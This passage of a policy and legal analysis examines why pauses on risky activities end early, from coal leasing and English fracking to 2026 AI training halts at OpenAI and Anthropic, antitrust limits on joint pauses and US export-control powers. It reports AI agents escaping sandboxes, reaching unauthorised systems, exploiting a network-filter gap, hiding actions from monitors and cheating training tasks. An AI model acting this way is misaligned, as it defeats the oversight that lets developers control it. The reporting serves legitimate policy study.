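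The easiest conditions to check are often the least informative. Anyone can see whether an agency has issued a rule, but the nuclear regulator finished its rule while the country still had nowhere permanent to put the waste. For AI training, a government could require a developer to pass a fixed set of tests of whether its models can escape from a closed computer system. An evaluator could check whether a model passed, but the model might still escape later by a route the tests did not cover. Broader conditions, such as a finding that a model poses no unacceptable danger, are closer to what the public wants to know, but they depend more on the judgment of whoever makes the finding.

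## Why governments lift pauses early

Officials can lift a pause early even when its end condition is well written. Five causes often appear in explanations of these decisions: a new government took office, the halted product became scarce or expensive, a rival resumed the activity, an organised group was losing money, or officials came to believe that the danger had passed. Each cause fits at least one well-known case, but for each there is also a case where the pause continued despite the cause or ended without it.

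### A change of government and the coal pause

On 15 January 2016 President Obama's Interior Secretary, Sally Jewell, paused most new leases for mining coal on federal land, which supplied about 41 percent of US coal. Critics argued that the government ignored the effect on the climate and sold the coal too cheaply, since about 90 percent of lease sales attracted only one bidder. The pause was to last while Interior's Bureau of Land Management, which runs the leasing programme, reviewed all of it. Jewell expected the review to take about three years.

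The pause was narrow. According to the Department of the Interior's *Discretionary Programmatic Environmental Impact Statement to Modernize the Federal Coal Program*, it applied to thermal coal, which power stations burn, but not to the metallurgical coal used in steelmaking. Emergency leases and small lease extensions were exempt. Companies could also keep mining under their existing leases, which contained enough coal for about 20 years.

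The pause lasted just over 14 months. On 28 March 2017 President Trump told his Interior Secretary, Ryan Zinke, to amend or withdraw Jewell's order, and Zinke revoked it the next day. The Department of the Interior's *Concerning the Federal Coal Moratorium* briefly gave his reasons: the review would cost many millions of dollars and finish no earlier than 2019, and a long halt did not serve the public interest. Zinke also cancelled the review, which made the end condition impossible to meet.

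Few pauses have been lifted early so clearly because of a change of government. Coal was not scarce, and demand for it was falling. Mining companies had lost little, because they still had two decades of reserves. Zinke did not claim that the unfinished review had answered the questions about prices and climate.

Yet two earlier coal pauses ended roughly as planned. The department halted most coal leasing in the early 1970s and fully lifted the halt only in 1981, after completing a review and adopting a new leasing system. The halt stayed in place when a Democratic president replaced a Republican in 1977. Congress imposed another in 1983, which the department extended and then lifted in 1987, again after a review. The disputes behind both pauses were mainly about how to lease coal. By 2017 the two parties also disagreed about whether the country should burn less of it, which gave a new president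 more reason to end the pause then in effect at once.

### How the courts treated the lifting

Environmental groups, the Northern Cheyenne Tribe and four states sued over Zinke's order. They argued that the National Environmental Policy Act, which requires agencies to study the environmental effects of major decisions, applied to lifting a pause. The government replied that it had merely returned to its normal policy, and that nobody would suffer harm until it approved a particular mine.

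In *Citizens for Clean Energy v. U.S. Department of the Interior* (2019), Judge Brian Morris of the U.S. District Court for the District of Montana ruled against the government. He reasoned that lifting the pause was a new decision with possible environmental effects because it reopened land to leasing. He relied on an earlier appeal ruling about the permanent rule that followed the forest-road pause. In that case, the appeals court had held that the Bush administration needed an environmental review before replacing the rule, even though the rule had been in force for only seven months.

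Morris did not restore the coal pause in 2019. He let the bureau decide the scope of its review and put off choosing a remedy until the review was finished. About a month after the ruling, the bureau published a 35-page draft. The bureau assumed the pause would have ended in March 2019 anyway, so it studied only the effects of resuming leasing 24 months sooner, and only for four leases. Morris declined to cancel Zinke's order in *Citizens for Clean Energy v. U.S. Department of the Interior* (U.S. District Court for the District of Montana, 2020). The plaintiffs had not yet formally challenged the quality of the review.

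They then did so, and Morris agreed with them in *Citizens for Clean Energy v. U.S. Department of the Interior* (U.S. District Court for the District of Montana, 2022). When Zinke lifted the pause, companies had applications pending for at least 1.8 billion tons of coal at 28 mines, and the bureau had ignored nearly all of that coal. On 12 August 2022, Morris reinstated the pause until the bureau completed an adequate review.

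Part of his reasoning is questionable. He was right that Jewell's order contained no three-year limit. But he also wrote that the order did not say the pause would end once the review was complete, although Jewell had told the bureau to apply the limits "until the completion" of the review.

President Biden's Interior Secretary, Deb Haaland, had already revoked Zinke's order in April 2021, without restoring Jewell's pause. In *Citizens for Clean Energy v. U.S. Department of the Interior* (2024), three Ninth Circuit judges dismissed the lawsuit as moot because the order it challenged no longer existed. They also threw out Morris's judgment, which ended the reinstated pause. The judges noted that the government seemed to be keeping to a "de facto moratorium" anyway.

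When the second Trump administration announced in April 2025 that it would never complete Jewell's review, the Department of the Interior (2025) said the appeals court had found that Haaland's order ended the pause. The judges had described this as the government's position without ruling on it, and said that anyone who disagreed would have to bring a different lawsuit.

The pause that Morris reinstated lasted about 18 months, longer than the original. But after seven years of litigation, no appeals court had decided whether Zinke broke the law.

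### What the law demands of a government that lifts a pause

The broader US rule comes from *FCC v. Fox Television Stations*, a 2009 Supreme Court case about swearing on television. An agency that changes its policy must acknowledge the change, show that the new policy is lawful and give good reasons for it. It does not have to prove that the new policy is better than the old one. But it must give a more detailed explanation if the new policy is based on facts that contradict its earlier findings, or if people have relied heavily on the old policy.

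Zinke's order would probably have met the basic test, because it openly revoked Jewell's and gave reasons. The states' best argument was that Zinke ignored her preliminary finding that taxpayers were not receiving a fair price for the coal. The order did not discuss prices or the climate. Morris never ruled on this argument, because he wanted the environmental review finished first.

*Fox* suggests that officials can make a pause somewhat harder to lift by publishing detailed findings about the danger, which their successors would then have to address. This protection is limited because a new government may accept every finding and still decide that the benefits of resuming are worth the risk.

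Other limits on lifting a pause depend on how it began. An agency that imposed a pause through a formal rule with public comment will usually need the same procedure to repeal it. If Congress imposed the pause by statute, it can repeal it without giving reasons. If a pause expires, there is usually no decision to challenge.

Opponents who sue to keep a pause in place also need standing, which requires a specific injury. The coal plaintiffs could point to ranches, rivers and a reservation close to particular mines. People who fear a more general danger, such as a pandemic or an accident that could happen anywhere, would find it harder to show one. Environmental review has also become a weaker basis for a challenge since *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025), in which the Supreme Court told judges to defer more to agencies about what a review must cover.

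### What resumed after the coal pause

Very little coal leasing followed Zinke's order. In 2018 the government argued in court that it had approved no new leases since lifting the pause, and its 2020 review identified only four leases that the order had made possible.

The market was a large part of the reason. In October 2025 the government offered 167 million tons of coal in Montana and received one bid of $186,000, about a tenth of a cent per ton, Newsday reported. It rejected the bid and postponed a larger sale in Wyoming. S&P Global counted three sales that autumn without an acceptable bid. Wyoming Public Media (2025) also blames a declining market for more than a decade of slow leasing in the Powder River Basin, the country's main coal region, although the Biden administration had closed the basin to new leases.

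A later sale in Alabama did much better, raising over $46 million, but it was for metallurgical coal, which Jewell's pause had never covered (Department of the Interior, *Interior Coal Lease Sale in Alabama Generates over $46 Million*).

### An energy crisis and England's fracking pause

The US congressional drilling bans lapsed in 2008 after a sharp rise in oil prices. England's pause on fracking also ended during an energy crisis, but the government restored it five weeks later.

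Fracking companies pump fluid into shale at high pressure to crack the rock and release gas. On 26 August 2019 a magnitude 2.9 tremor occurred near a Cuadrilla well in Lancashire, and the regulator suspended work there. On 2 November the government extended the halt to all of England. The UK government's *Government ends support for fracking* cited the regulator's finding that nobody could accurately predict the probability or size of such tremors. A ministerial statement reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2019) accepted that tremors this weak were unlikely to cause significant damage, but called their effect on local people unacceptable.

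Ministers paused fracking by announcing a policy rather than passing a law. They said they would normally refuse the consent a company needs before fracking, until someone produced "compelling new evidence". A later minister could therefore lift the pause by announcing a different policy.

Jacob Rees-Mogg, the business secretary, lifted England's fracking ban on 22 September 2022, sixteen days after Liz Truss became prime minister. DW's *UK lifts fracking ban in England* (2022) quotes his department as saying it wanted to strengthen energy security while Russia was cutting gas deliveries to Europe. IEMA's *Government lifts fracking ban and considers bypassing local planning* reports that ministers also considered classifying fracking sites as nationally important infrastructure, which would have let companies avoid the usual local planning process.

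The government published a review by the British Geological Survey on the same day. The geologists had found that forecasting tremors was still a scientific challenge, so the condition for ending the pause had hardly been met. UKOOG (2022), the onshore oil and gas industry's association, emphasised that the geologists had called for more data. This is a reasonable point, because a halt on fracking stops companies from collecting some of the evidence that might allow it to end.

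Rees-Mogg asked people near fracking sites to "tolerate a higher degree of risk and disturbance", as quoted in Drill or Drop's *Government says people living near fracking sites should tolerate more risk* (2022). He did not argue that fracking had become safer. Argus Media's *England fracking ban lifted to boost UK energy supply* reports that companies had to stop work after any tremor of magnitude 0.5 or more, a limit he considered too low.

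The market turmoil that followed her tax cuts had already badly weakened Truss before a chaotic vote in Parliament on 19 October on a Labour attempt to ban fracking. She resigned the next day. Her successor, Rishi Sunak, signalled on his second day in office that he would reinstate the pause, and his business secretary, Grant Shapps, did so on 27 October. Gas prices had fallen since August, but the crisis was not over. Cuadrilla's head complained in the company's *UK Government Reimposes Moratorium on Hydraulic Fracturing in England* (2022) that the government was turning away domestic gas in the middle of it.

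The shortage probably made it easier for Truss to lift the pause, but her successor still restored it. Both prime ministers belonged to the same party and had the same majority in Parliament, so a pause can be vulnerable to a change of leader even without an election. Shapps (2022) explained in a letter to Conservative members of Parliament (MPs) that the new administration had listened to their reports of constituents' views. Some supporters of the restored pause also cited the geological review, including the MP Helen Grant, who used its findings on forecasting tremors to defend the pause.

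Lifting the pause had almost no practical effect. S&P Global (2022) reported that companies still needed consent, planning permission and environmental permits for each site, and that the government had promised only to consider applications. Nobody fracked a well in England during the five weeks the pause was lifted. The gas company IGas hinted at legal action afterwards, according to Drill or Drop's *IGas hints at legal action as government issues new WMS on fracking* (2022). As with deepwater drilling in the summer of 2010, companies had permission to proceed only briefly before a new halt began.

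### A rival's return to nuclear testing

In late 1958 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons, without a binding agreement, while they negotiated a test ban treaty. President Eisenhower first promised a one-year halt, then extended it to the end of 1959. He then declared the United States free to resume testing but said it would give notice first. The halt continued for another 20 months without any promise to maintain it.

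On 30 August 1961 the Soviet Union announced that it would resume testing, and it exploded a bomb two days later. It must have been preparing for some time. The United States resumed underground tests on 15 September.

The Soviet tests explain the American decision well, but not the Soviet one. The Soviet government cited the dispute over Berlin and France's nuclear tests, which had begun in February 1960. Its weapons designers also had new bombs to test, including the largest ever exploded.

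The next US pause lasted despite much more provocation. In October 1992 Congress halted nuclear tests for nine months, allowed a limited number after that until September 1996, and banned them from then on unless another country tested. President Clinton repeatedly extended the initial halt, even though China tested a weapon in October 1993. China and France carried out further tests by the end of 1996. India and Pakistan tested in 1998, which ended the statutory ban under its own terms, and the US Senate refused to ratify a global test-ban treaty the following year. North Korea tested six times between 2006 and 2017, but the United States did not resume testing after any of these tests.

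A government's decision to resume testing seems to depend more on what a rival could gain from testing than on whether the rival tests. In 1961 the Soviet Union was close enough to the United States in weapons technology for a long series of tests to look threatening. By the 1990s the United States had carried out more than 1,000 tests and was investing heavily in computer simulations and experiments that stop short of a nuclear explosion, so a test by India or North Korea did not threaten its lead.

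The pause has come under renewed pressure. On 30 October 2025 President Trump said he had ordered the military to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. Three days later his energy secretary, Chris Wright, said the planned tests would not involve nuclear explosions. By early 2026 the United States had not announced an explosive test, and its last one was on 23 September 1992. US officials have also said they suspect Russia and China of very small secret tests. Suspicion that a rival has resumed could put pressure on a pause even without proof.

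### Losses for organised interests

The economist Mancur Olson argued in 1965 that small groups with a lot at stake organise more easily than a large public whose members each have little at stake. A pause often creates this imbalance, because a few companies lose revenue every month while everyone else benefits from a slightly lower risk.

The coal lawsuit shows that such groups can be persistent. By 2022 the government no longer defended its environmental review, but the National Mining Association, Wyoming and Montana did. When they lost, they appealed and got the reinstated pause thrown out. Such opposition does not explain the original lifting very well, though, because the pause had cost mining companies little by March 2017. The companies may have cared more about future leases, or about what the review would recommend.

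England's fracking companies had more immediate losses, and the government restored the pause anyway. The people at risk were also a small group with a lot at stake. They lived near identifiable sites, had campaigned for years, and could put pressure on MPs who feared losing their seats. Olson's argument therefore seems to apply best when a danger is spread thinly across the public. If the danger falls mainly on a few places, local residents may be able to organise as well as the industry does.

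### Whether new safety evidence came first

Of the early liftings described so far, the end of the deepwater drilling pause was the most closely connected with safety. Interior Secretary Salazar said new rules had reduced the risks, and his department had in fact written some. The case is still mixed, because operators could not yet show they could contain another blowout.

Governments lifted the other pauses without evidence that the activity had become safer. Zinke cancelled the study that might have provided some. The British government had a new study, but when it lifted the pause, it asked the public to accept more risk. The United States resumed nuclear testing in 1961 because of Soviet weapons. Fallout was still dangerous, although testing underground limited the danger.

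Asking people to accept more risk can be honest and reasonable, since a risk that seems unreasonable when gas is cheap may be worth taking in a shortage. But whether the risk is worth taking is a political judgment, which scientists cannot test as they could a claim that tremors had become predictable.

Evidence of safety does not guarantee that a pause will end, either. The whaling ban continued after scientists had worked out how to calculate safe catches.

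### What the cases cannot show about cause

Governments usually lift pauses early for several reasons at once. Truss took office during an energy crisis, so nobody can say whether she would have lifted the fracking pause without one, or whether Boris Johnson would have lifted it if he had stayed in office. The coal pause ended under a president friendly to the coal industry, so the industry's influence is hard to separate from the change of government.

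To measure how much each cause matters, a researcher would have to record how often pauses continued even when that cause was present. No study seems to have done this for temporary pauses.

Christopher Berry, Barry Burden and William Howell did a similar study of US federal domestic programmes created between 1971 and 2003. *After Enactment* (2010) found that Congress was more likely to end a programme when Congress's partisan make-up had shifted since the programme was created. That supports giving weight to changes of government. But pauses may well be more fragile than these programmes, because most of the programmes spent money on people who wanted to keep it, while a pause mainly burdens people who want it to end.

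## Pauses that companies and scientists impose on themselves

A company can halt its own work without a statute, an administrative record or a public comment period. Because the halt is not a government order, nobody can ask a court to set it aside for poor reasoning. US courts rarely second-guess directors who slow a project for safety reasons, but customers could sue if the halt broke a contract.

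Outsiders usually can't enforce a voluntary pause, because they have no right to sue if the company resumes early. A regulator or an investor might argue that the company's broken public promise had misled people, but this would be more likely to lead to a fine or damages than to a new halt. A voluntary pause therefore lasts only while the people who declared it have reasons to keep it.

### The recombinant DNA pause

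In the early 1970s biochemists learned to join DNA from different species and copy the result inside bacteria, usually *Escherichia coli*, which also lives in the human gut. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* recounts that the biochemist Paul Berg paused some of his experiments after a colleague warned that genes from a tumour virus could endanger laboratory workers.

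In July 1974 Berg and ten other scientists asked the rest of the field to stop as well. *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg et al., 1974) named two types of experiment to defer. One would give bacteria antibiotic resistance, or the ability to make toxins, that they did not already have. The other would join DNA from animal viruses, including cancer-causing ones, to DNA that can copy itself. The scientists asked colleagues only to weigh carefully any plans to join animal DNA to bacterial DNA.

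The letter set no end date. Scientists were to wait until someone had better evaluated the hazards or developed adequate ways to stop the molecules from spreading. That condition was vague, and its signers admitted that their concern rested on "judgments of potential rather than demonstrated risk". But they also asked for an international meeting early the next year and for NIH to set up a committee to write guidelines, so people knew roughly when and where scientists would discuss the condition.

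The meeting took place in February 1975 at the Asilomar conference centre in California, with about 150 scientists, several lawyers and 16 journalists. The participants concluded, though not unanimously, that the research should go ahead under strict rules. NIH issued its guidelines in July 1976, matching precautions to the type of experiment, from ordinary laboratory practice up to airlocks and showers on exit. Some experiments also required a weakened strain of *E. coli*, of which only about one bacterium in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory.

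The National Library of Medicine and Berg (2004), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, both report that scientists everywhere kept to the pause. Berg is not a neutral witness, but scientists had good reasons to comply. NIH funded the vast majority of this research and could withhold its money. Biologists were used to taking guidance from NIH committees, and many felt a professional duty to observe the pause. Berg adds that they wanted the science to move forward and did not want other people to write the rules. Congress never passed a restrictive law.

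Scientists also gave up fairly little by pausing. The pause covered a few kinds of experiment, and there was little money to be made yet. Herbert Boyer, who co-wrote the letter, did not co-found Genentech, an early company built on the technique, until 1976.

The danger turned out to be small. Berg wrote in 2004 that scientists had done hundreds of millions of such experiments without any documented harm to public health. Distillations magazine reports that in March 1977 he told a television interviewer that the pause had been right at the time, but that he did not know whether he would do it again.

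He also doubted that the same approach would work for later disputes, such as those over stem cells and genetically modified crops, because economic interests and ethical conflicts had already hardened opinions. In 2026, as in 1974, some of the people doing the work warned about it. But his point about economic interests applies to AI too. AI companies compete for customers and investors, and no single funder can make them all comply.

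### OpenAI's pauses in August and September 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both halted parts of their training in 2026 without a government order. The table lists the main halts before Anthropic decided in November to delay its next model.

| Company | What it halted | Dates | What it did or required before resuming |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on its latest models meant for release | Two weeks, announced on 18 August | Stronger isolation and wider monitoring |
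| OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement-learning run | Until 28 August | New safety and security requirements |
| OpenAI | Training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models | 20 September to 1 October | A repaired network gap and further attack tests |
| Anthropic | Higher-risk reinforcement-learning environments | Several weeks, disclosed on 31 August | Real-time monitoring, and manual review for some environments |

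OpenAI's two-week pause in August followed the attack on Hugging Face and early evidence that Astra, a model it was developing, might be dangerously good at hacking. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), it was the first time the company had paused any development over safety. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced the pause in the past tense, so the public apparently heard of it only once it was over.

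OpenAI used the time to move its research into more tightly closed computing environments and to extend its monitoring. If the monitors flag a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. OpenAI estimated that monitoring uses about 20 percent of the computing power used to run the models being watched. That demand continues after the pause, which gives a company a reason to loosen its safeguards later.

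The largest run stayed on hold for longer. In August OpenAI planned to train at a smaller scale first, to test its safeguards and collect more evidence that its models were aligned, meaning that they behaved as intended. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reported that the run had restarted on 28 August, once new safety and security requirements were in place. OpenAI also reported that in a simulation based on the Hugging Face attack, an earlier model targeted off-limits systems in 56 percent of tests and Astra in none. But the company did not say how much evidence of alignment it had required before restarting, so outsiders could not tell how demanding the condition was.

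The second pause followed a smaller incident on 20 September, when an agent in a training run was supposed to search a stored copy of the web but used a gap in the filtering of internet addresses to reach a public chatbot. According to the company's report, quoted in IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models*, OpenAI had to confirm that the gap was closed and do more red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses, before it could resume. 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026) notes that ChatGPT stayed available throughout. OpenAI also decided never to restart the training run in which the incident happened.

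For the red-teaming, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research systems. Some succeeded, using software flaws that nobody had known about. The company patched the flaws, cut its frontier training off from the internet and improved its monitoring and shutdown systems. It resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the incident. OpenAI had stopped only the affected run at first and decided on the wider pause later, so most of its training may have been halted for less than 11 days. (Some wire copies, including the one NDTV published, date the incident to 2 September, which would make the gap 29 days. Probably someone dropped a zero.)

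OpenAI said it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The statement does not rule out a route that is harder to exploit.

Outside checking was also limited. On 22 October, three weeks after the restart, the safety evaluators METR and Redwood Research published a pilot review of OpenAI's internal systems from earlier in the year. They found several new vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. According to The Straits Times, OpenAI told the evaluators it had patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes. These may not have been the fixes made during the September pause, but the public had to rely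 on OpenAI's account of both.

### What Anthropic halted

Anthropic's summer pause came after it disclosed on 30 July that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during three security evaluations. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the company stopped external cybersecurity evaluations of unreleased models and, for several weeks, stopped using its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments, the sets of simulated tasks on which models practise. Most of this training had resumed by 31 August, with a new classifier that looks for escape attempts. Some environments were still awaiting human review, and others were awaiting an improved classifier.

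Earlier in the year Anthropic had imposed a less visible halt. In April it froze all changes to its training environments for about a month, because it was producing new ones faster than it could check them. It flagged more than 10 percent of the environments in use for problems such as tasks that a model could pass by cheating, and returned them to use only after repairing them. It also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and each team had to meet set criteria before returning to its old job.

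Outsiders learned of most of this months later. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that in mid-August Anthropic said developers would not need to pause its most capable models if they followed the safeguards in its latest risk report. Some of Anthropic's own training was probably on hold at the time. This is consistent with its statement, since it halted only certain environments, but it shows how little a rival or a regulator can learn from public statements about whether a company is pausing.

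These halts lasted from days to several weeks, and each company decided for itself when to resume. Both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public, which gave them a reason to keep the halts short but also to avoid another embarrassing incident. The record is not enough to tell which reason mattered more.

### Anthropic's changed promise

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, committed the company to pause training of more capable models if its safeguards were inadequate. Version 3, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment. Anthropic no longer promises to stop if it lacks a significant lead over its competitors.

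The company's reason was that it should not be the only one following such a rule. It had hoped that rivals would make similar promises and that governments would turn them into law. If a careful company stops alone, less careful ones may overtake it. The gu-log blog post *Anthropic Tears Up Its Own Safety Promise* (2026) grants that OpenAI and Google published safety frameworks, but claims that nobody else promised to stop training, and points out that Congress passed nothing. The claim about rivals is overstated, because OpenAI's Preparedness Framework also called for halting development at its highest risk level until adequate safeguards existed.

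Critics reply that a promise to pause is worth having only if it holds when pausing would hurt the company. The new version replaced firm commitments with published goals that Anthropic can miss without breaking a promise. The promise is weaker still because it applies only when Anthropic has a lead. By Amodei's own account, leads in the industry are short, so that condition may seldom be met.

However, the old promise was weaker than many people thought. Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy, and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. Anthropic still paused some of its training in August, after abandoning the promise, so a serious incident seems to have mattered more than the wording of its policy. OpenAI, which also paused in August, said it was acting on a commitment to slow or stop work that it could not sufficiently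 safeguard.

### The calls for a joint slowdown

A pause that bound every major developer would remove the fear of being overtaken, at least by the other participants. In July, days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, employees of frontier AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement calling for an international capacity to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Perez counts 1,293 signatories, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

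Amodei went further on 12 September in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which proposed placing outside evaluators inside the companies and agreeing on checkpoints tied to what new models can do. The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the essay the same day, and OpenAI's Sam Altman committed the company to accepting the evaluators. Endorsing the essay did not oblige anyone to stop training at a particular point, so it did not amount to a joint pause.

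Anthropic says that a company can put safety before speed in its own decisions, but that pacing across the field requires governments and companies to work together in a way that others can verify. It wants a "lawful, verifiable, effective" mechanism for this. Altman took a similar view in August, saying that the whole field would have to coordinate but that OpenAI would act alone in the meantime. His statement is copied in the forum thread *OpenAI claims to have paused frontier RL training for now*.

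### Whether competitors may agree to stop

The word "lawful" in Anthropic's statement matters because antitrust law might prevent the coordinated pause Anthropic had raised, as Felstead (2026) warned in June in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* It is almost impossible to sue a company for pausing on its own, but others can challenge an agreement between companies to pause together.

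Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade". According to Lawfare, courts treat plainly anti-competitive agreements, such as price fixing, as illegal whatever the justification, and judge most others under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. Lawfare presents a coordinated pause as a hard case.

The argument against a joint pause is that companies compete by making better models, so agreeing to stop training means agreeing to stop competing. Antitrust enforcers have challenged similar agreements before. In 1969 the US Justice Department accused the large car makers of conspiring to hold back pollution controls, and the companies settled without admitting it. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of about €875 million for agreeing with Daimler to limit how well their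 diesel cars cleaned exhaust gases. Unlike those agreements, which held back a beneficial technology, a training pause would be meant to hold back a dangerous one, though this difference may help the companies' defence less than it seems to.

In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court considered a professional society's rule that stopped engineers from competing on price. The society argued that cheap bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Court refused to weigh that argument, because the rule of reason is about effects on competition, not whether competition is good for the public. AI companies could therefore struggle to defend a pause just by proving that it made people safer. They would do better to show that it also helped competition, for example because shared safety tests let customers compare models. They could also point out that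 the pause was short, left existing products on sale and covered only the most dangerous training.

Whether parallel pauses violate antitrust law depends largely on whether the companies agreed to them. In *Brooke Group*, a 1993 case about cigarette prices, the Supreme Court said it is "not in itself unlawful" for rivals to watch and match each other's prices. By the same reasoning, OpenAI could probably pause lawfully after seeing Anthropic pause. The risk grows if a company announces that it will stop only if its competitors do, because that begins to look like an offer.

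Companies may also lobby together for a government pause. The Supreme Court has protected joint lobbying since 1961, even when the resulting law would reduce competition.

The existing antitrust exemptions are a poor fit for an actual agreement to pause. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993 guarantees that courts will judge research ventures under the rule of reason, and it can limit the damages they pay. The Mercatus Center cites it in a proposal to presume that joint AI research is lawful. But Congress wrote the Act to help companies do research together, and its definition of a venture leaves out most agreements that restrict a member's other research. The Defense Production Act gives companies a defence against antitrust claims if they take part in a voluntary agreement that the government has approved for national defence. Its usual purpose is to increase supply,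 so using it for a halt would be hard to justify.

The Justice Department can also tell companies by letter, in advance, whether it intends to sue them over a plan. The letter would not stop a state or a private plaintiff from suing, and a private plaintiff who wins an antitrust case normally receives three times the damages.

Officials have shown interest in clearer antitrust rules but little enthusiasm for an AI exemption. The two federal antitrust agencies withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration in December 2024 and asked for public comments on possible new ones in February 2026 (Arnold & Porter, *Antitrust Agency Insights*, 2026). In April the acting head of the Justice Department's antitrust division said he wanted the United States to be an AI giant but also wanted to be sure companies did not break the law on sharing information (Semafor, *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to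 be AI giant*, 2026). State attorneys general opposed exceptions for particular industries, according to a law firm's alert, *State Attorneys General Signal Enforcement Priorities for Competitor Collaborations*.

The uncertainty may already be discouraging less drastic forms of cooperation. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, but only models they had already released. The International Center for Law & Economics cites an argument that antitrust concerns may limit joint testing of unreleased models.

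Congress could solve the problem by exempting from antitrust law a defined kind of pause, with a time limit and a government supervisor. It could also order a pause. Antitrust law would hardly affect companies that only obey such an order, because they have made no agreement with each other, but they could challenge the order in court.

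## Federal power to pause frontier AI training in the United States

A government-ordered pause would not create an antitrust problem for the companies, but no federal statute clearly authorizes any official to order one. The closest real example is the export-control directive of 12 June 2026, which cut off access to two finished Anthropic models but did not stop the company from training new ones.

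### The June 2026 directive

Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 to the public three days earlier. As Perez explains, Fable 5 was the same model as Claude Mythos 5, which only a small group of cyber-defenders and infrastructure companies could use. In Fable 5, classifiers sent requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model.

The government's letter arrived at 5:21 pm on a Friday, and Anthropic switched both models off for everyone that day. The letter's bar on foreign nationals applied even to those inside the United States and those employed by Anthropic. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5*, calls the order the first known US use of export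 controls on a particular frontier model.

The letter cited national security but gave no details. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said it had received only verbal evidence of a way around Fable's safeguards, and that the method amounted to asking the model to read some software and fix the flaws. The demonstration had found a few minor, already known vulnerabilities, which Anthropic said other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could also find. It objected that no developer can yet block every such bypass, so applying the same standard across the industry would stop almost all new releases. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but only under a statute with a fair and transparent process.

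The last restrictions ended on 1 July, and the government never named the statute behind them.

In the same month, the government got a second delay without issuing an order. It asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6, and OpenAI complied under protest, then released the model in July. According to Perez, the request was based on voluntary agreements from August 2024, under which OpenAI and Anthropic let a federal testing body examine their models. A customer who lost money because of the delay would have had no government order to challenge.

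### A lawsuit that came eight days before the end

Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer in San Jose that makes drafting and case-management software for lawyers, challenged the June directive in federal court in Washington on 23 June. Its developers include Canadians working in Canada, who had lost access to the model they used. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) quotes the complaint's claim that ground lost to competitors during a suspension "cannot be regained after the fact". This is an argument for irreparable harm, and Legion said it would seek a preliminary injunction.

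Legion argued that the government had exceeded its powers under the Export Control Reform Act and the International Emergency Economic Powers Act and violated the Administrative Procedure Act (MLex, *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5*, 2026). The last claim was probably the weakest, because Congress exempted most decisions under the Export Control Reform Act from the Administrative Procedure Act, including its provisions on judicial review. A company can still argue that officials acted entirely outside the export statute, but the Supreme Court said in 2025 that such claims rarely succeed.

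Legion had some basis for an argument, though. Fable's customers never received a copy of the model. They sent text to Anthropic's computers and got text back. In 2009 the Commerce Department had advised cloud companies that letting a foreign customer use computing capacity was not in itself an export. The government could have answered that a model that finds software vulnerabilities gives its users more than computing capacity.

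Access returned eight days after Legion sued, and no court is known to have ruled on whether the directive was lawful. The government would have had a good argument that the case was moot.

A different measure against Anthropic did reach court. The Pentagon had labelled the company a supply-chain risk after it refused to let the military use Claude for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance. A federal district judge ruled the label illegal, according to the Washington Examiner's *Federal judge rules War Department's designation of Anthropic*. So judges will sometimes rule against the government in a dispute with an AI company even when officials cite national security.

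### Why export controls fit training badly

Export controls govern who receives a good or technology. The law firm Steptoe explains in *The Weekly Inference* that once the government places a model under export controls, giving a foreigner abroad access to it is an export that needs a licence. The rules also cover "deemed exports", in which a company releases controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States. But a company that trains a model in Texas with American staff is not exporting anything. Anthropic could still train a successor to Fable during the 19 days of the June restrictions.

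The Commerce Department could restrict training more directly by controlling the software and methods that developers use for it. Foreign nationals without permanent residence could then work on a training run only with a licence. AI companies employ many foreign researchers, so this might delay some runs considerably. The controls would not stop a company with enough American staff, and a judge might well suspect that the department was using nationality as a pretext for a halt it had no power to order.

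The Act also covers some activities by Americans, such as helping anyone develop chemical or biological weapons. The department could argue that training a model that might teach people to make such weapons counts as helping. That argument is weak, since the developer isn't trying to make a weapon and may be training the model to refuse such requests.

### Emergency economic powers after the tariff ruling

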